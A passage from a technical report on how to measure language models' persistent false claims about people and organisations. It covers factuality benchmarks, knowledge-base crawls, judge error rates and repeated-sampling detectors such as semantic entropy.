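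They also describe how, instead of recalling a rare fact, a model tends to give a common answer that fits most similar people, for example that somebody born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. It can learn to do this because training rewards it for predicting likely text. The model could easily give the same default answer in every conversation, so a persistent false belief about an obscure person may not come from anything the model read about that person.

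### Where models stand now

The leading tests of the past two years still pair a short question with a stored answer, but people or software write the questions from documents rather than from triples. OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). At the time, its own GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both got fewer than half right. Haas and colleagues at Google cut the set to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates (119 questions were about when Colombian towns were founded) and questions whose sources disagreed, and by favouring questions that leading models got wrong.

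Some of the remaining questions are about fairly obscure people. One is how many games the basketball player Matija Radović played for his college team in one season. The published scores are for 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced, but two of the scores show a lasting problem with how such tests rank models.

| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 553 | 192 |
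| Wrong | 436 | 163 |
| Abstained | 11 | 645 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and Claude Opus 4 seventh, although Gemini made far more false statements. Someone worried about defamation would probably prefer Claude. With web search on, models got almost everything right, so these results apply only to answers given without search. The success with search also depends on the answers being online, which Haas and colleagues made sure of.

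AA-Omniscience takes abstention more seriously. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain the method, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare new models. Software wrote 6,000 questions on 42 professional topics from authoritative sources. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A judge model then marks each answer as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$), and the firm computes

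$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to answer correctly. In October 2026 the firm switched to a new set of 3,000 questions, which leaves out those that had become too easy.

Leading models differ widely on the new questions. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a guessing rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, gives the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's two Gemini 4 models. Claude Fable 5.2 currently has the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

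| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | second to Fable 5.2 | 59% | 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the firm's published ones, which include a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. A higher guessing rate doesn't always mean more false statements. By these figures, Fable 5.2 guesses more readily than Opus 5.5 when it doesn't know the answer, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge.

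The rates also depend on the setup. Gemini 4 Carbon has a guessing rate of 11% with high reasoning effort and 4% with medium effort. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15% on the old questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A month later, its rate on the new questions was 4%. The firm warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores on the two sets are not comparable.

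### Why a guessing rate is not a rate of persistent claims

Artificial Analysis asks each question once, so a wrong answer may be a chance error or one the model would repeat. A guessing rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that a model would repeat 59% of its errors.

Jackson and colleagues justify running the test only once by noting that overall scores hardly changed when they repeated it ten times with a sample of models. That is a good reason to trust the ranking, but the total can stay the same while the individual errors change. Suppose two models are each asked for 1,000 birthdays they don't know. One makes up a new date for each person in every run, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, and the other repeats the same wrong date for each person. Both get nearly every answer wrong in every run and have the same guessing rate, but only the second has false beliefs about people.

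The prompt also tells the model to stay silent unless it is confident. Few users give that instruction, so models may well guess more often in ordinary use. And because the questions are about matters such as the heating value of coal coke, the benchmark can't show whether a model that guesses about those also guesses about an accountant's past.

A model that abstains can't assert anything false, so Gemini 4 Argon, which guesses less often, should have fewer persistent false claims on these questions than Opus 5.5. At most about 2% of Gemini 4 Argon's answers could be persistent errors, compared with about 17% for Opus 5.5. To find out how many are persistent, a tester would have to save each wrong answer and ask the question again.

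### A missing fact is not a false one

In the tests described so far, the tester chooses questions that come with answers. Claims that a model generates without being asked are harder to check. If a model generates the claim that a violinist's native language is Hungarian, and Wikidata has nothing about her languages, the missing information can be interpreted in two ways.

On the closed-world reading, which is unrelated to closed-book answers, the database is complete, so any claim missing from it is false. For example, if your name isn't on an airline's passenger list, you don't have a seat. On the open-world reading, the database contains only some of the true claims, so a missing claim may be true or false.

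A closed-world test, which treats any fact missing from Wikidata as false, would produce many false alarms. Veseli and colleagues had BERT fill gaps where Wikidata gave no object, kept the answers in which BERT was most confident, and asked people to check samples. About 82% of the native languages and 90% of the citizenships were correct, and a closed-world test would have marked all of these correct answers as false. At that accuracy, BERT could have raised the number of native-language entries in Wikidata from 260,000 to 5.8 million, which suggests how much was missing.

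A tester should therefore use three verdicts. Let $K$ be the set of triples in the database, and let $(s, r, o)$ be the model's claim, with subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$.

- The claim is supported if $(s, r, o)$ is in $K$.
- It is contradicted if $r$ can have only one object for each subject and $K$ gives a different one.
- Otherwise it is undetermined.

"Born in" allows only one object. If the database lists the accountant's birthplace as Leeds, it contradicts the claim that she was born in York, though the program has to treat a suburb of Leeds as compatible with Leeds. "Worked for" allows many objects, so a record of one employer can't refute a claim about another. Many relations, such as a charity's director, allow only one object at a time, so the program also has to compare dates.

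Complete lists are an exception. If the attorney general's notice in the Wolf River case names every party to the lawsuit, a company that isn't on it was not a defendant, so the closed-world reading is correct for that question. The same is true of complete lists of members of parliament or Olympic medallists, but most facts about people aren't on any such list.

Accusations, the most damaging claims, are also the hardest to refute with a knowledge base, because databases, like web pages, rarely record that somebody has no convictions. Wikidata lets editors state that a property has no value, but nobody does this for the criminal records of millions of people. Checking a knowledge base may therefore support a true accusation, but it nearly always leaves a false one undetermined.

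One remedy is to apply the Hamburg court's rule from the Campact case, which amounts to treating a claim as false when the knowledge base doesn't support it, but only if the claim is damaging. Some of those claims will be true, so the tester should report them under a separate heading as unsupported accusations.

The other two verdicts can also be wrong. A claim marked as supported may rest on an entry about a namesake, and a claim marked as contradicted may be right if the database is wrong or out of date. Carefully prepared answer keys have this problem too. Each SimpleQA question came with references from at least two people. Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 of the questions against those references and search results, and dropped 145, about one in eight, because they were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. If a model repeatedly gives an answer marked wrong on such a question, the error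 may be in the key.

### Why most alarms can be false

These mistakes matter most when false claims are rare. Suppose a tester collects 10,000 claims, of which 5% are false, and has a fairly good judge model check them. The judge flags 90% of the false claims and mistakenly flags 10% of the true ones.

There are 500 false claims, of which the judge flags 450. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 true ones. That makes 1,400 flags, of which only 450, or 32%, are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the claims is false and the judge flags a share $h$ of the false claims and a share $f$ of the true ones, then

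$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Most of the flags are wrong because true claims outnumber false ones nineteen to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of the true claims produces more flags than correctly flagging a large share of the false ones. If a newspaper published the 1,400 flagged claims as "false claims by chatbots", about two thirds of them would actually be true.

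A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose another judge with the same error rates reviews the 1,400 flagged claims.

| | False claims left | True claims left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 500 | 9,500 | – |
| After the first judge | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| After a second, independent judge | 405 | 95 | 81% |
| After a second judge that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 405 | 475 | 46% |

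The independent judge raises the figure from 32% to 81% but misses 45 more errors, on top of the 50 that the first judge missed. Two judges are rarely independent, though. If both read the same web page about the wrong accountant, both will probably make the same mistake, and the figure will stay much closer to 32%. It is better to give the second judge different sources, or to pay a person to check the 1,400 flags, which is far less work than checking 10,000 claims.

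Asking the model again is no substitute for this check, because the model repeats true claims too. Suppose 90% of the wrongly flagged true claims recur in fresh conversations, but only 40% of the false ones do. Keeping only the claims that recur leaves 180 false claims and 855 true ones, and the share of flags that are correct drops from 32% to 17%.

How many flags are right depends as much on the starting share of false claims as on the judge. If 1% of claims about famous people were false, only 8% of the flags would be right, compared with 79% if 30% of claims about obscure people were false. Testing obscure people would therefore work better if the judge were equally good for both groups, but for most claims about an obscure person it will find no evidence either way. In practice, testers get good evidence mainly about famous people, whom models rarely get wrong.

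### What this method can reach

Few methods test a fixed set of facts better than questions from a knowledge base. They cost little, and a tester can put the same ones to every new model and compare the results. Each question has a correct answer, so no verdict is left undetermined. The tester can also sort the results by relation or by popularity, which isn't possible with a collection of complaints. Keeping most questions private helps prevent developers from training on them, deliberately or not. When Artificial Analysis revised its test, it dropped the 600 questions it had published.

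The method could also be adapted to detect persistent false claims better than current benchmarks do. A tester could draw people and companies at random from Wikidata, ask only about relations with one correct object, repeat each question in several wordings and in fresh conversations, and record which wrong answer comes back. This would give an assertion rate for each error. It would cost perhaps twenty times as much as a single run, though a tester could save money by choosing each new question based on earlier answers.

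Repetition does not overcome the limits of the database, however. Veseli and colleagues put Wikidata at about 100 million entities and 1.2 billion statements, an average of twelve per entity, but most of the statements concern well-documented entities. After He and colleagues removed subjects without a Wikipedia page, over 4 million of the remaining 10.5 million entities still appeared in only one or two triples, enough for one or two questions each. Records are thin partly because they cost money to create. Veseli and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate of $2 for each triple entered by hand.

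Test designers narrow the choice of questions further. *The FACTS Leaderboard* requires every answer to be in Wikipedia, so that the model has probably seen it in training. This is reasonable for a test of memory, but it excludes the people about whom models are most likely to invent things. The 41 relations in LAMA include birthplaces, employers, record labels and twin towns, but none cover crimes, lawsuits or scandals.

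A tester can take names from Wikidata and add a question such as "Has this person ever been convicted of a crime?" But somebody has to think of each accusation first, so this method can miss false beliefs that nobody thinks to ask about. A tester probably wouldn't ask, for example, whether Robby Starbuck had shot a man in the leg. To find false claims like this, the tester has to ask the model open-ended questions about a person, and many of the resulting claims will have no stored answer to compare them with.

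## Asking models to state everything they claim to know

A fixed set of questions can reveal only the false claims its designer thought to check for, a limitation that researchers call availability bias. A tester can get around this by giving the model only a name, asking for everything it can state about that person or organization, and checking the claims it makes.

The answers also contain other names. If an answer about a charity includes its director's name, the tester can ask about the director next. A program that keeps doing this can collect millions of claims without anyone choosing the questions.

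### From one name to millions

Cohen and colleagues built the first crawler of this kind, LMCRAWL, in 2023. It asked a model to list the relations that matter for a name, such as employer or birthplace, then asked for the object of each relation in a separate question and allowed "don't know" as an answer. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that LMCRAWL followed names for only two steps and collected fewer than 100 triples from each starting point.

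GPTKB, a series of crawls led by researchers in Dresden, asks for all the triples about a name in one request, which makes it practical to cover millions of names. The crawl works like this:

1. The researchers choose a seed entity, the name from which the crawl starts. They used Vannevar Bush, an American engineer and science administrator. The choice hardly matters, because facts about almost anybody soon lead to New York or the Second World War.
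2. The program asks the model for every fact it knows about the seed, written as triples. The prompt mentions 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 to 10 for obscure ones, and it tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.
3. Another prompt asks whether each object is a named entity, such as Tufts University, or a plain value, such as a date.
4. New named entities join a queue, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 for each of them. The names in the seed's triples form the first layer, the names in their triples form the second, and so on.
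5. The program merges different wordings of the same relation, such as "located in" and "is located in". The newest version also merges different names for the same entity and tries to keep namesakes apart.

Giordano and Razniewski give the figures for the original crawl. The same group then crawled GPT-4.1 and later GPT-5.1. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the GPT-4.1 crawl, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the GPT-5.1 crawl.

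| Crawl | Model | Triples | Entities | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 27 hours |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 18 days |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 70 days |

The first two crawls stopped at the tenth layer with names still in the queue. Smaller crawls on one topic can run until no new names appear. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that has let anyone start such a crawl in a web browser since November 2026. In one of the paper's examples, a crawl about San Francisco with a $30 budget, the model GPT-6-Luna claimed that the Transamerica Pyramid has two wings near its base. The wings are near the top, a detail that benchmarks are unlikely to cover.

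### What GPT-4.1 claimed about 1.2 million people

Ghosh and colleagues audited GPTKB v1.5 and counted 1,200,692 entries that GPT-4.1 had classed as a person or human, about a fifth of the total. The count includes some people twice and may include some who don't exist. In an automated check of entities of all kinds, Hu and colleagues found web evidence for 85% and none for 11%.

Because the claims are in a database, one query can list everyone to whom the model attributes a religion (81,675 people) or a sexual orientation (4,594). The audit found such claims mainly about people whose public role involves religion or sexual orientation, such as bishops and campaigners, but it gives no separate accuracy figure for these claims. About 31% of the nationalities in the database are American and about 1% are Chinese, so searching it would turn up few false claims about people in China.

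To measure accuracy, Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 triples from each layer. A program searched the web for each triple's subject and object together. A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, then read snippets from the top five pages and labelled the triple true, plausible or false. About 75% were true, or 80.5% including the plausible ones. Triples about people scored slightly below those about locations, the best-scoring subject area, and well above those about sports.

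| Subject area | Judged false | Judged plausible | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 17.5% | 6.8% | 75.7% |
| Persons | 19.3% | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Organizations | 20.0% | 7.8% | 72.2% |
| Business | 23.0% | 8.1% | 68.9% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 8.4% | 67.5% |

Accuracy did not clearly fall in the deeper layers, although fewer and fewer of the entities there appeared in Wikidata. This is surprising because models did much worse on obscure subjects when tested with ready-made questions. A likely reason is that in a crawl the model generates both the names and the facts, so it can leave out whatever it hasn't learned, which it can't do when the questions come from Wikidata. With 100 triples per layer, each figure also has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, and a well-known person can turn up in a deep layer because nothing led there earlier.

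### How many of the "false" claims are false

An automated check of 1,000 random triples from GPTKB v1.5 labelled 19.5% false. Hu and colleagues also had 100 triples checked by hand. About the same share were correct as in the automated check (75%), but only 14% were incorrect. The other 11% were undecidable, mostly because part of the triple made no sense.

The gap between 19.5% and 14% is probably related to how the judge searched. For GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues compared three judges. One received the results of a fixed search, much as in the audit, while the other two wrote their own searches.

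| Judge | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed search | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, own searches | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, own searches | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

The judges labeled roughly the same share of claims true, but Llama labeled the rest false, while the other two mostly labeled them plausible. Both the model and the search method differ in this comparison, so either could explain the disagreement. The disagreement is still a good reason to distrust any "false" label based on a handful of snippets, since the judge may have applied it to claims the snippets didn't mention.

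The hand check is therefore the better guide to GPTKB v1.5, but it covered only 100 triples, so the true share of errors could be from about 8% (eight million false triples) to 22%.

GPTKB 2.0 looks much more accurate. One of its creators checked 200 triples by hand and found 94.5% true and 2% false. Possible causes of the improvement are a newer model, better handling of names, and a one-sentence description of the subject that the checkers could see. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that automated judges accepted 92.8% of triples as true with the description and 80% without it.

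Some of that difference is legitimate, because nobody can check a claim about "John Martin" without knowing which John Martin it concerns. But the model under test writes the description. If it wrongly called an accountant a convicted fraudster, a judge that relied on the description might accept other claims that fit it. The crawler also puts the description into the prompt that asks the model for facts about her, so one wrong sentence could affect her whole entry.

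### Contradictions within the database

Some errors show up without outside evidence. If the database records that Anna is married to Ben, it should also record that Ben is married to Anna. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16% of marriages and 23% of sibling relations appear in both directions.

Most of these are gaps rather than contradictions, because the model may not have mentioned the marriage when listing facts about Ben. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages that the model had listed for only one spouse and asked GPT-4.1 who the other spouse was married to. The model named the expected person in 9 cases and returned nothing in 13. They counted the other 78 answers as hallucinations. Asking directly about one relation can evidently produce false claims that did not appear when the model was asked for everything it knew.

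They found other inconsistencies too:

- About 112,000 entries name an alias that has its own entry, so the database counts at least 2% of its entities twice.
- More than 4,000 family relations connect a fictional character with a real person. For example, the wife of Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* turns into the historical Eliza Hamilton.
- The relation "children" sometimes leads to names and sometimes to a number.

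They also examined 50 triples that they could not verify by hand. In 32, the object was wrong, usually something closely related to the right answer. For instance, GPT-4.1 listed William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he had represented the 17th. Errors like this are easy to believe because the details around them are correct. In another nine, the subject was obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. In the last nine, the relation made no sense, probably because the program had merged two relations that mean different things.

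### When the program makes the false claim

Those last nine errors may have come from merging relations rather than from the model. Merging "founder" with "founder of" reverses a claim, so a company appears to have founded the person who started it. A crawler that merged "charged with" and "convicted of" would do far more harm. Human checkers judged only 89% of the relation merges they sampled from GPTKB 2.0 to be correct.

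Merging people who share a name is just as risky. GPT-5.1 claimed that Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino, was influenced by Eleonora Gonzaga, which was his mother's name. But the database already had an entry for another Eleonora Gonzaga, who lived a century later and married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II, and the program matched the new name to that entry. The database now lists the empress as an influence on the duke, which GPT-5.1 never claimed. A judge would correctly mark the triple as false, but the tester would blame the model for the program's mistake.

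Suppose two accountants have the same name, and one has a fraud conviction. The model describes both women correctly, but a crawler that identifies people by name alone puts all the facts in one entry. One woman's employer then appears next to the other's conviction, exactly as if the model had confused the two.

GPTKB v1.5 identifies entities by name alone. GPTKB 2.0 tries to separate namesakes in several steps:

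1. When a name comes up, the program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names.
2. It shows a model the triple in which the name occurred, along with the descriptions of the five entries. The model picks a match, declares the name new, or answers that it is unsure.
3. If the name is new, the model writes a one-sentence description based on the triple.
4. The program compares this description with those of entries that have exactly the same name, in case the first search missed one. The database contains 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law", so five candidates are not always enough.

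Hu and colleagues checked 100 of the program's decisions of each type. The program was right 98 times when it merged two identical names, 91 times when it merged two different names, and all 100 times when it kept two identical names apart.

Smaller models are worse at merging duplicate entities. In the crawls that Giordano and colleagues ran with open models, 78% of the sampled merges were correct. Their tool has a cautious setting, which raised the figure from 73% to 87% for a crawl about ancient Babylon but left 1,104 entities instead of 662, many of them duplicates. The cautious setting is probably still better for finding defamatory claims, because a duplicate wastes some checking time, while a wrong merge can attribute a conviction to an innocent person.

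Before reporting a false claim from a crawl, a tester should look up the original answer. GPTKB 2.0 keeps the triple in which each name occurred and the candidates the program considered. The tester can then ask the model about the person in a new conversation, including a detail that rules out other people with the same name.

### Whether a second crawl finds the same names

A crawl queries the model about each name only once, so a false triple in it is only a candidate for a persistent false claim. Repeating the whole crawl is a poor test of persistence.

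Giordano and Razniewski ran ten identical crawls of GPT-4.1-mini on each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. To compare the sets of names $A$ and $B$ from two crawls, they divided the number of names in both by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the series and 0.51 for the companies. In the Babylon crawls, it was 0.22 for names missing from Wikidata and 0.51 for the most popular quarter of names. If two crawls each list 100 names, 0.22 means they share about 36 and 0.51 means they share about 68. Some mismatches are only differences in spelling, which is why the looser comparison described earlier gave higher figures.

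The triples also vary between crawls. One crawl produced 14 triples about King Hammurabi and another produced 40, including all of those 14. For the Celestial Bull, a mythical creature, two crawls found facts and the other eight found none.

A claim's absence from the second crawl is weak evidence that the model wouldn't repeat it. Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 names that had appeared in one crawl but not in another. The main reason was that the name leading to them was missing, so the program never asked about them. If a false claim about an accountant is in the first crawl but not the second, the model may still make it every time somebody types her name.

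One of their remedies is to keep only triples that occur in at least three of the ten crawls. This makes the database more stable, but obscure names recur least often, so the filter would remove many of the claims that a search for false beliefs about little-known people should find. It also doesn't separate true claims from false ones, since the study did not check accuracy. It seems better to collect candidates from one crawl and then ask the model about each one directly.

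Some crawls do not finish on their own. With Llama 4 Scout, the Babylon crawl had produced 440,000 names and 2.5 million triples when the researchers stopped it after four days, while GPT-4.1-mini produced about 1,700 names. The Llama 4 Scout names included Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947, and many made-up Wikidata identifiers.

### The same names for every model

BeQu, the benchmark from *Beyond Questions*, avoids these problems by using a fixed list of 10,000 entities and a similar request for everything the model knows. Giordano and Razniewski collected evidence for each entity in advance, storing its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, about 150,000 documents in all, and cut the documents into passages of at most 500 characters. The judge, Gemma 4 26B, is given the ten passages most relevant to a triple and labels the triple as supported, contradicted or left open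 by them.

They tested 20 models on 500 of the entities, with five runs per model. Precision is the share of a model's triples that the passages support. Recall is the share of the facts in the stored documents that the model's triples cover.

| Model | Triples per entity | Supported (precision) | Unsupported | Contradicted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 92.8% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 8.9% |
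| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0% | 27.2% | 8.8% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1% | 30.5% | 14.4% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 27.6% | 54.3% | 18.1% | 5.6% |

No model combined the highest precision with high recall. GPT-5 Nano was right most often because it produced very few claims, while Gemini 3 Flash covered the most facts but made many more unsupported claims. For somebody worried about false statements, the number per entity matters more than the percentage. Multiplying the columns gives about one contradicted triple for every eight entities from GPT-5 Nano, and about four per entity from Gemini 3 Flash.

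The recall figures depend on the stored documents. In a test with 100 entities, 20 documents contained 55% of the information in 50 documents. Recall is therefore useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show what share of all the facts a model can state.

### Contradicted and unsupported claims

Across all 20 models, the passages contradicted 11.5% of the triples and neither supported nor contradicted another 24.2%. The error rate is almost certainly lower than the combined 36%, because a claim can count as unsupported even when the collection contains evidence for it. Giordano and Razniewski tested the judge on facts taken from the stored documents themselves, and it found support for 91.5% of those from Wikipedia but only 56.2% of those from other web pages. Often the right passage was not among the ten given to the judge, and some of the web facts were garbled.

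The "supported" label is much more reliable. The judge accepted only 2.2% of Wikipedia facts whose objects had been swapped, for example by giving one person another's birthplace.

The contradicted claims mostly concern types, places, dates and nationalities. One model gave 1977 as the birth year of the cinematographer Robbie Ryan, who was born in 1970 according to Wikipedia. Another said that Marie-Françoise Plissart, who is Belgian, was French. An invented criminal conviction would almost always be classed as unsupported rather than contradicted, as it is with knowledge bases.

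All three models tested on ten subject areas scored lowest on people, using a measure that combines precision and recall. The reasons for the low scores differed between models.

| Model and subject | Supported | Unsupported | Contradicted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, persons | 81.6% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4, organizations | 87.6% | 8.6% | 3.8% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, persons | 35.3% | 49.5% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
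| DeepSeek V3.2, organizations | 55.1% | 37.1% | 7.8% | about 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout, persons | 42.9% | 32.9% | 24.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, organizations | 53.0% | 32.9% | 14.1% | 4.8% |

GPT-5.4 scored badly mainly because it returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 entities in any other area. Giordano and Razniewski suspect its safety training makes it withhold claims about people. DeepSeek answered more freely, and the judge found support for barely a third of its claims about them. For all three models, the share of claims that were contradicted was nearly twice as high for people as for organizations.

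An empty list doesn't show that a model has no false beliefs about somebody, since a different prompt may bring them out. Giordano and Razniewski also tried LMCRAWL's method of asking a separate question for each relation. For GPT-5.4, the share of supported triples fell from 71% to 52% and the contradicted share rose from 11% to 15%, while triples per entity rose from 25 to 31. The method therefore produces roughly 70% more contradicted claims per entity, which makes it better for finding errors, though worse for building a database.

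How much a model states also changes between versions. GPT-5.2 covered far fewer facts than GPT-5.1, and later versions covered more again. A false claim that disappears after an update may therefore reappear in a later version that states more.

### Entities that do not exist

Using invented names removes the need for a judge. Giordano and Razniewski's 100 made-up entities include the Valdora Strait, the Helios Prize for Digital Arts and the Mediterranean Logistics Coordination Agency. The models could have returned an empty list for each.

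| Model | Invented entities it described | Triples about them | Triples per described entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | about 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | about 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | about 7 |

Llama was the easiest to fool, but DeepSeek produced three times as many made-up facts, so the ranking depends on which problem a tester cares about.

The result applies only loosely to real people. Some of the names suggest an answer, so a model that places the "Gulf of Varennes" near Varennes is making a reasonable guess. The name of an obscure accountant gives fewer clues. A tester could still mix invented accountants into a list of real ones. If the model describes the invented accountants in as much detail as the real ones, its unsupported claims about the latter deserve little trust.

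### Why LLMpedia found so few refuted claims

Because people usually read paragraphs rather than triples, Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, again starting from Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article. GPT-4.1 nano extracted up to ten claims from each of 1,000 randomly sampled articles and compared them with Wikipedia. For the 567 articles with a Wikipedia counterpart, it judged 68.4% of the claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable.

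At first sight this conflicts with the audit of GPTKB v1.5, which found slightly more true claims but many times more false ones. Several differences could contribute:

- GPT-5 mini is a different model from GPT-4.1, and writing an article is a different task from listing triples.
- LLMpedia's judge read the Wikipedia article about the subject. The audit's judge read five search snippets, which may have concerned a namesake.
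- LLMpedia's judge could answer that the evidence was insufficient. The audit's judge had to choose between true, plausible and false.

The last difference probably matters most for the share of false claims, given how differently the three judges of GPTKB 2.0 labelled the claims they could not confirm. It helps to treat both results as ranges. If a share $r$ of the claims is refuted and a share $u$ is undecided, the share $F$ that is false must satisfy

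$$r \le F \le r + u$$

provided that the judge makes no mistakes. For LLMpedia, $F$ is between 1.2% and 31.7%. For the hand check of GPTKB v1.5, it is between 14% and 25%. The second range lies entirely within the first, so the two studies could both be right.

Saeed and Razniewski prefer the lower end of their range. Between the first and the sixth layer, the share of supported claims fell from 94% to 56% and the unverifiable share rose from 4% to 43%, but the refuted share never went above 2%. They conclude that the model's claims about obscure subjects are false no more often than its other claims, and that there is just less evidence to check them against.

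That may be too generous. When evidence runs out, the judge can't refute claims either, so the refuted share would stay low even if the model were inventing more. Among the claims that the judge could decide, the refuted share did rise, from 1.3% in the second layer to 3.5% in the sixth. The judge also makes mistakes. A person who reviewed 33 claims with each verdict counted 24 refuted claims in total, compared with the judge's 33. Refuted claims that the judge misses matter more, because it labels so many claims unverifiable. If one in 33 of those were actually refuted, the overall refuted share would go from 1.2% to 2.1%.

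For the subjects without a Wikipedia article, Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected websites, such as those of governments and academic publishers. They found usable pages for 311 of 433 subjects. Those pages supported 57.6% of claims and refuted 0.6%. The other 122 had no usable evidence, and an accountant would most likely be one of them.

### What a model does not volunteer

Open requests remove the need to guess which false claims a model makes, but they reveal only the claims it happens to mention. These seldom include accusations. Ghosh and colleagues found about one explicitly negative relation, such as "convicted of", for every 200 American politicians in GPT-4.1's entries, and practically none for German politicians. Politicians attract more accusations than most people, so a crawl would probably yield very few about accountants, even if the model readily makes them when asked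 about lawsuits.

The crawl also has to reach the accountant. It can find many entities that the usual databases lack. In a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata. But more than half of all entities in GPTKB 2.0 occur only once, so the crawl found each of them through a single mention. If the accountant hadn't appeared in GPT-5.1's output about her firm or her town, the crawl would have missed her. Crawling other models would lead to other people. When Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of three models, only 7.3% of all the subjects were common to all three.

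A tester interested in accountants should therefore start with a professional register instead of Vannevar Bush, make the open request for every name on it, and then ask separate questions about employers, qualifications and court cases. GPTKB 2.0 cost about 0.7 cents for each name it explored, so the open request would cost around $700 for 100,000 accountants. But at ten triples each, the answers would contain a million claims, most of them about people for whom there is hardly any evidence to check.

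## Repeating and rewording questions to separate stable errors from chance ones

When prompted for all available information about an accountant, a model may include a fraud conviction in its answer, but a single answer can't show whether the claim would recur. The obvious test is to ask again. Researchers have used repeated questions since at least 2023, but mostly to find answers that change, which they treat as suspect.

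### Disagreement as a warning

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, is an early method of this kind. It takes one answer from a model, generates several more from the same prompt, and checks how well each sentence of the first answer agrees with the others. If the others contradict a sentence or leave it out, the method flags that sentence as probably made up. It needs no database or access to the model's internals, so it works on any chatbot.

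Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead of words. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the steps: sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

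$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times who employs the accountant and gets ten different firms. Each group contains a tenth of the answers, so $H = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$, the highest value possible with ten answers. The tester then asks ten times whether she has a criminal record, and the model answers each time that she was convicted of fraud. All ten answers form one group, so $H = 0$, the lowest possible value. The method flags the employer but not the false conviction, which gets the same score as a real one would.

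Farquhar and colleagues say their method is for "arbitrary and incorrect" answers, which they call confabulations. The wrong employers fit that description. People who treat low entropy as a sign of truth are right on average, because models repeat correct answers more than incorrect ones, but they will be wrong about persistent false claims.

### Errors that recur in every sample

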